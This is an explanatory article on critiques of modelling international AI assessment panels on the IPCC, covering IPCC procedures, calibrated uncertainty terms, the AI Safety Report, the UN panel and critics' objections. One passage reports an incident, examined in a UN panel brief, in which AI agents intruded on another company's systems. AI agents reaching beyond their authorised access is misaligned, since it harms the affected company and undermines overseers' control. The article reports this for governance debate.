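# Critiques of the IPCC as a model for assessing artificial intelligence

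## How the IPCC works and how AI panels came to be modelled on it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations (UN) body that reviews climate research for governments. Its reports are scientific assessments, structured reviews in which many experts tell decision-makers what researchers know, how certain they are, and what they still dispute. Since 2018, governments, academics and technology executives have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence (AI). Commentators compare two existing projects with the IPCC, and both now publish reports. The first is the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the British government commissioned in 2023 and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The second is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly.

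Some critics think AI is the wrong subject for an IPCC-style panel. They argue that AI has no settled physical theory, that companies hold the key data, that the technology changes too fast, that its risks do not form one subject, and that its experts disagree. Others think the IPCC is a poor model for any subject, including climate. A third group would keep the idea of a panel but change its design. Most of these arguments depend on particular features of the IPCC.

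### How the IPCC produces a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. The Panel itself consists of representatives of its 195 member states, who meet in plenary sessions to decide which reports to produce and to elect a Bureau that guides the scientific work. A separate group of hundreds of volunteer scientists writes the reports. They do no new research for the IPCC. Its fact sheet explains that they assess literature others have published and may discuss the implications of different policies, but do not tell governments which to adopt (IPCC, 2024).

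The IPCC also has no regulatory power. Its assessments feed into negotiations under the UN climate convention, where governments make the decisions. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a brief for the UN University, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) trace this division of labour to a UN committee on atomic radiation. Since 1955 that committee has evaluated radiation risks and left other agencies to set standards. By their account, the IPCC added the requirement that governments approve the summaries line by line.

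The authors work in three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how societies adapt, and Working Group III ways to limit it. Each group writes one volume of an assessment report, and a shorter Synthesis Report then combines their findings.

Governments are involved from the start, when the IPCC decides what a report will cover. They nominate experts for a scoping meeting, as do the Bureau and the IPCC's observer organisations. The Bureau chooses the participants, who draft an outline of chapters and topics. The plenary then decides whether to go ahead and agrees the scope, schedule and budget. *New Assessment Cycle*, a scholarly reconstruction from the IPCC's archives, traces the outline back further, to the governments' decision to run another cycle and their election of a new Bureau. All of this now happens before the Bureau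 appoints any authors. Until the Fourth Assessment Report, according to *Order of Scientific Assessment*, the authors were in place before the outline was final.

The IPCC next calls for author nominations, and the call stays open for about three months. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the Bureau may add others whom it knows through their publications. According to the IPCC, each Bureau member marks first and second preferences, and a support unit uses these to draft a list. The unit weighs expertise, range of views, region, gender, and the mix of newcomers and veterans. The Bureau comments on the draft and approves the final version. *Order of Scientific Assessment* points out that some qualified people never enter the pool because they do not hear of the call, their government does not nominate them, or their country submits no names.

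For the Seventh Assessment Report, now in preparation, the IPCC (2025) chose 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees. Those chosen come from 111 countries. Of them, 51 per cent are from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 44 per cent in the previous cycle, and 46 per cent are women, up from 33 per cent.

The authors then write a first draft from the published literature. They prioritise peer-reviewed work but may also use grey literature, meaning reports, preprints and company documents that have not passed journal peer review. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes government and industry reports as sometimes crucial and says the author team is responsible for checking their quality. This matters for the comparison with AI because much writing about the IPCC gives the impression that it uses only journal articles.

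Two rounds of review follow. In the first, experts from anywhere in the world may put themselves forward to comment on the draft, and the IPCC admits those with relevant expertise. This round normally lasts eight weeks. The authors then revise the draft and write a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that governments will later approve. In the second round, governments and experts review both documents for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have dealt with every comment. At the end, the IPCC publishes the comments and the authors' replies.

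In its formal procedures the IPCC (2013) distinguishes three levels of endorsement:

- **Approval** means that governments have discussed and agreed the text line by line. This applies to the Summary for Policymakers.
- **Adoption** means that they have endorsed it section by section. This applies to the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which delegates go through roughly a page at a time.
- **Acceptance** means that they regard the text as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without having debated its wording. This applies to the full volumes, often thousands of references deep, which carry a notice that governments have not approved them in detail.

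Governments negotiate the wording of a summary a few pages long and leave the chapters to the authors. The approved summary has to be consistent with the chapters, and the authors attend the session to check that it is. But after governments accept a volume, the authors may still change its chapters where needed to match the summary, so wording that delegates negotiate can lead to edits to the scientific text. Whether government approval is worth this effect on the chapters is one of the main disputes about the model.

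A full cycle takes five to seven years. The current one began in July 2023 with the election of the new Bureau. The plenary agreed the outlines of the three main volumes in February 2025, and the Bureau named the authors that August. The IPCC expects the first volumes in mid-2028, more than three years after the plenary agreed the outlines, and the Synthesis Report by late 2029.

### Calibrated language

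The IPCC has a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, so that "likely" in a chapter on glaciers means the same as "likely" in a chapter on rainfall. The current form of this calibrated language goes back to Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, to which the IPCC still refers its readers. They defined two scales. One gives the probability of an outcome:

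| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap on purpose. "Likely" covers probabilities from about two in three up to certainty, so an outcome that is very likely is also likely, and authors pick the narrowest term that their evidence supports. They may base the probability on statistics, model runs, or expert judgment. "About as likely as not" means roughly even odds, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against using it to express a lack of knowledge.

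The other scale expresses confidence, which is a judgment about how well founded a finding is. It has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and no percentages attach to them: a finding with high confidence does not have, say, an 80 per cent chance of being true. Authors derive the level from two separate ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate the agreement in the literature as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, and confidence rises as either of them improves. The position in the grid also governs what authors may claim:

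| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | Authors' judgment | Authors' judgment | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Ratings only | Authors' judgment | Confidence or probability, if possible |

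In the bottom left corner, where studies are few and conflicting, authors report "limited evidence, low agreement" and assign no level of confidence. Elsewhere, two teams could rate the evidence and agreement identically and still assign different levels of confidence, so each team has to write out its reasoning in the chapter, in what the IPCC calls a traceable account.

The more IPCC authors know about a quantity, the more precisely they may describe it. If the processes behind it are poorly understood, they give only the ratings for evidence and agreement, and explain what governs the outcome. If they know whether it will rise or fall but not by how much, or know its size only to within a factor of ten, they add a level of confidence where they can. If they can defend a range, they try to attach a probability to it. They give a full probability distribution only for findings in which confidence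 is high or very high. Because the vocabulary includes terms for weak and contested evidence, an assessment of AI could use those terms even if good forecasts were unavailable.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups of experts tend to converge on one view and then hold it too firmly. They suggested that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. They also urged authors to describe improbable outcomes with severe consequences, because risk depends on both the probability and the size of the harm.

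### From the IPCC to AI, 2018 to 2023

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, first proposed copying this arrangement for AI in March 2018, when he called for an international panel as he released France's AI strategy. He and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced a joint plan that June. The mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in December 2018, describes an International Panel on AI that would become a "global point of reference" for research results and good practice. The two countries then tried to bring in others, especially within the G7 (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019).

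A few weeks after Canada and France announced their plan for an AI panel, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, made the fullest argument for it in *AI & Global Governance* (Miailhe, 2018). He credited the IPCC with laying the foundation for the policies that led to the Paris Agreement. He thought AI presented a similar mixture of complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity, and that a panel could supply "a solid base of facts and benchmarks against which to measure progress". Once those facts were established, he suggested, governments competing over AI might find some common ground.

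Though he admired the IPCC, he noted that critics had faulted its treatment of uncertainty as imprecise and dependent on value judgments, and its syntheses as insensitive to political and cultural context. An AI panel would have the same problems unless it addressed them. He also wanted it to scrutinise grey literature more closely than the IPCC did, because so much of the writing on AI was grey literature and some of it was fear-mongering.

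Others soon made the same comparison. In Switzerland, foraus' *Making Sense of AI* (2019) proposed the IPCC as a potential model for addressing several gaps in international governance, including that no one was responsible for monitoring and forecasting technical progress.

By then the Canadian and French plan was turning into the Global Partnership on AI. Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* (2020) reported that the partnership held its first summit in December 2020, two years after Canada began working towards it. The partnership came to include 28 countries and the European Union. Unlike the IPCC, it carried out its own research projects, and it never gained the IPCC's standing as the source governments turn to for the state of the science.

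The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 revived the original idea. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for it in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), published in the *Financial Times* on 19 October 2023. They complained that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI was and how fast it was developing, and that calls to regulate it were coming before that understanding. They wanted an independent body of experts to inform governments about current capabilities and make evidence-based predictions about the next few years.

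Eight days later the two men joined five others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in a more formal plan. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a body with worldwide membership, stable funding and no regulatory or policymaking authority. It would deal only with safety and security and leave other questions to other forums. At first it would only find facts. It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that the major developers would feel able to share detailed information.

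Suleyman and Schmidt admired the IPCC for doing no primary research and making no policy proposals, which they thought kept it clear of conflicts of interest. They added that computer scientists and researchers should staff and lead the new panel, with no political appointees or diplomats, and they presented this as working "in the same way". But the IPCC is a panel of governments, and diplomats negotiate its summaries word by word. The proposal borrowed the scientists' role in the IPCC but left out the role of states, which is what commits 195 governments to the findings.

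In another departure from the IPCC model, Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to rely on agreed metrics and to help produce them where none existed. The IPCC's closest equivalent is its task force on greenhouse gas inventories, which writes methods for measuring emissions.

### The Safety Report and the UN panel

Neither of the bodies that now exist follows the IPCC closely, and they depart from it most over who has the last word on the text:

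| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Two UN agencies, 1988 | UK government, with 28 countries and the EU, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| **Who writes** | Hundreds of volunteers whom the Bureau selects | Independent researchers under a chair | The 40 members |
| **Who approves** | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
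| **How often** | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year, with thematic briefs between |

The Safety Report came out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, within days of the proposal by Suleyman and colleagues. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) gives the report's stated purpose as to "facilitate a shared science-based understanding of the risks associated with frontier AI". Frontier AI meant the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and general-purpose systems are those that can do many kinds of task rather than one. The Safety Report covers only the risks of general-purpose AI, so it leaves out facial recognition, recommendation algorithms and most of the benefits.

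The British government alone set the procedures and gave full editorial control to the chair, Bengio. He leads writers from various institutions and regions, with senior advisers from universities, industry, civil society and government. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each have a representative on an expert advisory panel, who can comment on drafts and record dissent but cannot block any of the text. The Irish representative objected that the tone of the interim edition of May 2024 was excessively negative. The objection was published in a note and the text did not change, whereas at the IPCC such an objection would have gone into the negotiation of the summary.

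Bengio's team published the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The writers work from published sources and, like the IPCC's authors, use some that are not peer-reviewed.

The UN panel took longer to set up. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) traces its creation from October 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres formed an advisory body on AI, the same month as Suleyman's two proposals. In September 2024 that body recommended a scientific panel and a separate policy dialogue among governments, and member states endorsed both that month in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly created them in August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325. Part of the motive was to widen participation, since by the UN's count 118 countries had taken no part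 in any influential international process on AI governance.

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio chairs this body too, together with the journalist Maria Ressa, a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The members serve in a personal capacity and write the text themselves, and governments do not approve any of it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its contents as a broad consensus, with no member bound to endorse every point, and states that the members had full discretion over what to include. Like the IPCC, the panel has a mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, says the panel makes no recommendations so that its work does not become politicised.

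The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report less than four months later, on 1 July. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, but excludes military uses, which are outside the panel's mandate. Governments received it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN convened for all 193 member states (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). At the launch, according to the United Nations (2026), Guterres urged leaders to act together on "this shared evidence". Miailhe had hoped for much the same thing eight years earlier. However, the IPCC reports to treaty negotiations, where its findings bear on commitments that states have made or may make, while the UN panel reports to a forum for discussion that does not require governments to commit to anything.

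The members plan to write thematic briefs on particular developments as they arise. Their next annual report, which the UN calls the first comprehensive one, is due in time for the second session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The IPCC's next main volumes are due about a year later.

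## The argument that AI lacks what made climate assessment work

Many opponents of an IPCC for AI accept that the IPCC succeeded with climate change. They argue that climate research had certain features that made this success possible, and that research on AI lacks some or all of them. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Climate scientists had a settled physical theory, from which they could calculate roughly how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide would cause. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a larger or differently trained model will be able to do.
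2. Climate data are mostly public. AI companies keep much of the important evidence about their models to themselves.
3. The climate changes over decades, so a report that takes six years to prepare is still useful when it appears. AI changes within months.
4. The harms of climate change have one main cause, greenhouse gas emissions. The harms that people attribute to AI, such as fraud, unemployment and new biological weapons, have many.
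5. Climate scientists broadly agree about what is happening and why. AI experts disagree about whether the gravest risks are real.
6. The IPCC owes its authority with governments to these five features of climate research.
7. An AI panel built the same way will therefore not earn the same authority.

Critics seldom defend all five claims about AI, and they don't have to, because one missing feature might be enough to weaken a panel. The UN panel itself accepts part of the argument and differs from its critics mainly over what to conclude from it. According to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, when the panel released its preliminary report, Bengio said that AI capabilities were outpacing scientific understanding, and the panel acknowledged that safety tools often rely on the limited test data that companies disclose.

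The claim about where the IPCC's authority came from is harder to defend, because some of that authority, and some of the agreement among scientists, may have come from the IPCC's own work. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, notes that the IPCC found that the "balance of evidence" suggested a human influence on the climate only seven years after it was founded. A position paper, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), suggests that AI lacks a consensus because until recently little depended on having one. If so, the disagreement among experts is an argument for a panel, since they disagree partly because nobody has given them a reason to settle their differences.

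### An early proposal and its warnings

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues reasoned this way in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), four months before the Bletchley summit. The eleven authors, including Bengio, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They described four international institutions that advanced AI might require. One would set standards, another would widen access to the technology, and a third would carry out safety research. The fourth, a Commission on Frontier AI modelled partly on the IPCC, would build scientific consensus.

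They proposed the commission because experts disagreed so much, and they thought the disagreement might worsen as AI's effects multiplied. They also thought governments might have to act on some risks before any harm occurred, which is difficult without an accepted account of where the technology is heading.

Ho and colleagues doubted that the commission would succeed, however, because researchers had published little on the risks of advanced AI. By comparison, they noted, 234 scientists from 66 countries had written a recent IPCC assessment, using 14,000 papers. They suggested that, besides assessing existing research, an AI commission could encourage the missing research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. It might also start with a conceptual framework, a common set of terms that would let researchers combine scattered studies, as the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity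 had done.

Ho and colleagues also worried about politicisation. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no equivalent of climate science to "buffer against political interests". A nominee who departs from the evidence is easy to identify in a mature discipline, but in an unsettled one a government can find a well-qualified expert who sincerely holds the view it prefers. Ho and colleagues judged the commission's aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but warned that a body seeking wide political representation might therefore be unable to build consensus effectively.

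### Establishing facts and winning assent

Ho and colleagues' two worries concern different parts of the IPCC. It relies on its authors and reviewers to establish facts, and it seeks governments' assent by involving them in nominations, outlines and approval. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues regard even the IPCC's choice of software tools as partly political because of what they call its "social function".

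Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, thinks it is hard to balance what governments and scientists need from an assessment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments need assessments that take political realities into account, while scientists need freedom from political influence for their assessments to be credible.

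The differences between AI and climate do not damage both functions equally:

| Difference | Effect on establishing facts | Effect on winning assent |
|---|---|---|
| **No settled theory** | Large: authors cannot calculate what future models will do | Indirect: governments can more easily dismiss a forecast |
| **Private data** | Large: authors cannot check companies' claims | Moderate: countries without AI companies must take others' word |
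| **Rapid change** | Moderate to large: findings go out of date | Large if governments approve the text, since negotiation adds delay |
| **Many causes** | Small: the panel needs more kinds of specialist | Large: governments have no single quantity to negotiate over |
| **Expert disagreement** | Moderate: authors can report it but cannot resolve it | Large: each government can cite the experts who suit it |

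Rivalry between states is not a feature of the research, so the table omits it, but it could harm assent more than anything listed there. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the problem in reply to a proposal for an intergovernmental panel on global catastrophic risks. The commenter wrote that the IPCC had most of its success after the Cold War, when governments were willing to cooperate, and that competition between states and populist hostility to international bodies have grown since then. This is one person's view, but if it is right, progress in the science of AI would not solve the problem.

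A scientific panel can supply consensus, but governments' assent can also depend heavily on things it cannot supply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to clear scientific consensus, the availability of alternative technologies, and financial and technical help for developing countries.

Critics who predict deadlock over wording are objecting to government approval of the text, which neither existing AI panel requires. The objections about theory, data and pace still apply to both panels, because their authors have to work out what is true.

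### Three conclusions that critics draw

Some critics conclude only that an AI panel needs a different design from the IPCC's. Others conclude that such a panel will tell governments little that is useful, or that it will mislead them by making guesses look like settled science.

Any one of the five differences is enough to support the conclusion that the design must change. If AI changes within months, for example, a panel should report more often than every six years, even if the theory is good and the data are open. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) took this approach while the UN was negotiating the panel's mandate. It observed that the draft's call for "timely and adaptive outputs" set the panel apart from most scientific panels, whose subjects move slowly, and went on to recommend a mandate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds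 that AI involves more varied actors and more immediate competition than climate, and suggests that it may need new institutions. Most supporters of an AI panel could agree with these points.

Neither the lack of a theory nor private data is enough by itself to show that the panel will say little of use. Scientists without a theory can still measure what AI models do, and with a good theory outsiders could predict much of a model's behaviour without seeing the company's records. If the panel lacks both a theory and the data, it can neither predict nor observe that behaviour, so it has little to report. Rapid change could have the same effect by itself, but only if new models made most earlier findings irrelevant. The variety of AI risks and the disagreement among experts give weaker support, since a panel can assess risks one at a time and governments benefit from knowing what experts dispute.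 In every case the critic also has to show that no change to the panel's design would help. Ho and colleagues came close to this conclusion in their doubts about a representative commission, but they said only that it might fail.

Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate*, a July 2026 essay, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Its writer accepts that the UN panel's report is accurate but calls it "almost certainly useless". The IPCC has completed six assessment cycles since 1988, and global emissions are more than 50% higher than when it first reported. The writer argues that if settled science could not change what governments did about climate, a panel will not change what they do about AI, where the companies are richer and the competition is fiercer.

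This argument does not depend on any of the five premises about AI. It also conflicts with the argument at the start of this section, which holds only if climate assessment worked. It measures the IPCC's success by emissions, which the IPCC has no power to control and which might have risen further without it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, written after the Bletchley summit, also objects to the IPCC itself.

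A panel can mislead governments only if its findings are weak, whether because there is no theory, because companies control the evidence or because experts disagree. The panel must also obscure that weakness, and governments must trust it anyway. A critic therefore cannot easily claim both that governments will ignore a panel and that it will mislead them.

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden have come closest to making this charge against the UN panel. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus, but presented a "smoothed broad consensus" and noted only that no member endorsed every point. They also thought the panel relied on evidence it had itself questioned. It warned that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but based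 its claims about AI capabilities heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

One of their examples was the panel's estimate of how quickly the tasks that AI agents can complete are growing. According to The Straits Times, the panel put the doubling time at four to seven months. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel had not explained how it corrected for the source of its evidence, so readers cannot judge how far to trust the figure, though they did not show that it was wrong.

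Bengio has since drawn the distinction that critics say is missing. At a UN event in September 2026, he separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. If the panel's reports did the same for each finding, most of the criticism would no longer apply, because readers would know which findings were extrapolations.

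Other critics think the panel describes AI in a misleading way. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared its definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system, designed by people, that works towards "human-defined objectives". The UN panel refers to systems that "perceive, learn and act", and leaves people out of its definition. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this apparently neutral wording into policies that overlook developers' responsibility.

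In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a related complaint about the panel's first thematic brief. The brief examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argued that the panel treated the incident mainly as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI models pursue the goals people intend. They saw a failure of corporate oversight, which existing rules on company liability could address. These objections would stand even if AI had a settled theory and open data, because they concern who should be held responsible for an accident.

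One of the earliest attacks on the idea is harder to place among these conclusions. Four days after the Bletchley summit ended, ASU Fulton Schools' *An IPCC For AI Is A Failure Mode* (2023) announced an essay of that title by Brad Allenby, a professor of engineering and ethics at Arizona State University. ASU Fulton Schools describe the essay as examining both the potential for progress and the "dangerous pitfalls" of the summit's approach. Engineers use "failure mode" to mean a particular way a system breaks down, so the title suggests that Allenby wanted more than changes to the design.

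### What critics would build instead

As a fallback, Ho and colleagues proposed a set of scientific advisory panels that would be "less institutionalized and politically authoritative" than a formal commission. These panels could establish facts faster, but they would have less standing with governments, which would be somewhat less likely to accept their findings.

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) would rely more on monitoring. They liked that the IPCC draws on several independently developed models and reports an overall view, but expected AI companies to press an equivalent body to understate their risks. They saw a role for institutions that collect incident reports and data on how customers use AI models, and reopen a risk assessment when the data warrant it. They also wanted a neutral centre where companies could share warnings, and cited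 confidential incident reporting in aviation as a precedent. Monitoring can keep up with rapid change and does not require a theory of AI. However, it depends on companies to supply the data. Incident reports also arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas Ho and colleagues wanted governments to be able to act beforehand.

Another option is to leave governments out of the assessment. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes giving the task to NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, and using the IPCC's procedures as a guide. The conference already brings together many of the relevant experts, but governments would have less reason to accept its findings because they would have no part in them.

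Some scholars expect several institutions to share the work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Critics of those proposals also say that AI develops faster than institutions can respond and that countries disagree about its risks. These objections therefore apply to international AI institutions in general, and do little to show that another model would be better than the IPCC. As alternatives, the review describes a "regime complex", which is a collection of overlapping bodies, and a hybrid that takes different functions from the IPCC, the nuclear agency, the UN's civil aviation agency and other precedents. Either would suit a subject with many separate risks, though governments could then choose whichever body reached the conclusions they preferred.

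The Umeå researchers, Tucker and colleagues, asked for less in their July article, which called on the UN panel to explain how it decides what to write when its members disagree and to disclose each member's interests. The panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. The researchers said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they thought the panel should earn trust through openness, as climate scientists had.

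The Savage Minds essay expresses little hope for any advisory body. Only governments can pass laws, levy taxes and break up concentrations of power, so the essay urges readers to take power instead of trying to influence those who hold it. Whoever took power would still need advice on what AI models can do.

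## The argument that the IPCC is a poor model for any subject

Some critics would oppose an IPCC for AI even if AI resembled climate in every respect, because they think the IPCC distorts the science it assesses. If they are right, a settled theory of AI and open company data would not fix this problem in a panel modeled on the IPCC.

James Broughel and Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, made this argument in late 2023. Broughel was a senior fellow there, and Melugin directed its Center for Technology and Innovation.

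### The case against the IPCC

Broughel objected mainly to the pressure to conform. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that official statements from bodies like the IPCC push scientists into "artificial consensuses" and marginalise sceptics. His objection has some merit, because IPCC authors produce a joint text, and anyone who disagrees with a sentence has to persuade the team or give way. Once governments have approved the sentence, a scientist who disputes it appears to dispute the whole field. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors about the tendency to conform in 2010. However, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* points out, calibrated language lets a team report its disagreement instead of forcing a consensus.

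Broughel also repeated the charge that governments stack author teams with scientists who share their ideology. Governments have some opportunity to do this, since they nominate candidates and elect the Bureau that chooses among them. But the Bureau selected fewer than one in five nominees for the current cycle, so a government cannot count on its nominees being chosen.

An opinion article on Fox News from the same period adds that the IPCC selects authors opaquely, tolerates intellectual conflicts of interest and lets political representatives shape its final text. It also accuses the IPCC of sensationalising the science in its summaries. *Climate Science* (2008), an essay hostile to the IPCC, gives an example. Working Group II's summary warned of "hundreds of millions of people exposed to increased water stress". According to the essay, the study behind this warning showed that the total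 number of people at risk would fall by the 2080s, by up to 2.1 billion in one scenario. Both statements can be true because some regions would gain water while others lost it, but the warning mentions only the losses.

The Fox News article also objects to expert panels in general, arguing that knowledge about AI is spread among engineers, users and entrepreneurs, and that no committee can gather enough of it to base a plan on. This is a better argument against central planning than against assessment, because a panel can report what AI models do without trying to direct their development. Its forecasts, however, would suffer from the same gaps in knowledge.

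In *AI hysteria is out of control*, an article for the online magazine Spiked, Lewis called the IPCC a "debate-ender" that had shielded climate policy from democratic contest. He expected an AI panel to do the same. Yet governments that approve the same IPCC summaries choose very different policies. The Fox News article itself notes that China had recently permitted more coal plants than at any time in the previous seven years.

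Broughel's last objection was that an AI panel might drift from advice into regulation and end up approving frontier models before companies could sell them. He saw a foundation for this in a Bletchley summit agreement that committed leading companies to test their most advanced models under government supervision before release.

The IPCC has become less prescriptive since its founding. Its original mandate asked for "recommendations", including possible elements of a climate convention, but today it prescribes no policies. It has never had regulatory power, and neither existing AI panel has any. A government could cite a panel's findings to support a licensing law, but it would still have to pass the law.

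CEI describes its mission as reforming "America's unaccountable regulatory state" and says that it fights for deregulation. Spira (2024), in *Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI)*, adds that it promotes the view that carbon dioxide is beneficial. An organisation with these commitments has more reason to look for exaggeration in IPCC reports than for understatement. Its charges may still be true, and other researchers have tested the most important one, that the IPCC overstates danger.

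### The complaint that the IPCC understates danger

Many critics believe the IPCC errs in the opposite direction. Governments approve its summaries line by line and can resist sentences that threaten their interests. Fielder Cook (2023) complained that the summary of the latest synthesis report reflected political wrangling over key passages and played down feasible solutions. Scientists may also soften the text before diplomats see it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, which otherwise praises the IPCC's procedures, warns that seeking consensus can leave out extreme possibilities that policymakers need to know about. Participants in the September 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling expected company pressure to have a similar effect on an AI panel.

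*Climate change prediction*, a 2013 paper by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, sets out the evidence for understatement in climate projections. They reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what later happened, and interviewed scientists who had studied or assessed the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC's 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The IPCC's temperature projections were more accurate. Its first report projected too much warming, and the next three were broadly in line with observations. Since under-prediction was more common than over-prediction, Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama".

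They attributed this to scientists' ideal of restraint, and to scientists fearing false alarms more than missing real ones. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. A warm late winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often more pessimistic than the figures in IPCC reports.

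In the IPCC's 2007 report, the authors based their sea-level projection on the least alarming of the options they considered for the flow of ice into the sea. Observers had seen parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than models had simulated. The authors no longer trusted the models' treatment of flowing ice and had no agreed replacement, so they assumed that the flow would continue at roughly its current rate. They projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 and disclosed that this left out any further acceleration of the ice. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer.

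Brysse and colleagues had only a handful of studies to review, some of which used the same data. They also counted fast-growing carbon dioxide emissions as a sign of under-prediction, although emissions depend more on economies and policies than on climate science. Their case is strongest for sea level and weaker for climate assessments in general.

### How past temperature projections fared

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, a 2020 paper by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, addressed a narrower question by comparing 17 projections of global average temperature with the warming that followed each one's publication, up to 2017 at the latest. Fourteen of the projections came from research papers and one came from each of the first three IPCC reports. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between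 projected and observed warming included zero. Ten were consistent, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate, or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at how much each model warmed for a given change in forcing, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. They multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

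**Implied warming for a doubling = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing**

If a model warmed by 0.2 degrees while forcing rose by 0.4 watts, for example, the implied warming would be 1.85 degrees. Fourteen of the 17 projections were consistent with the same calculation made from observations, two were too high and one was too low.

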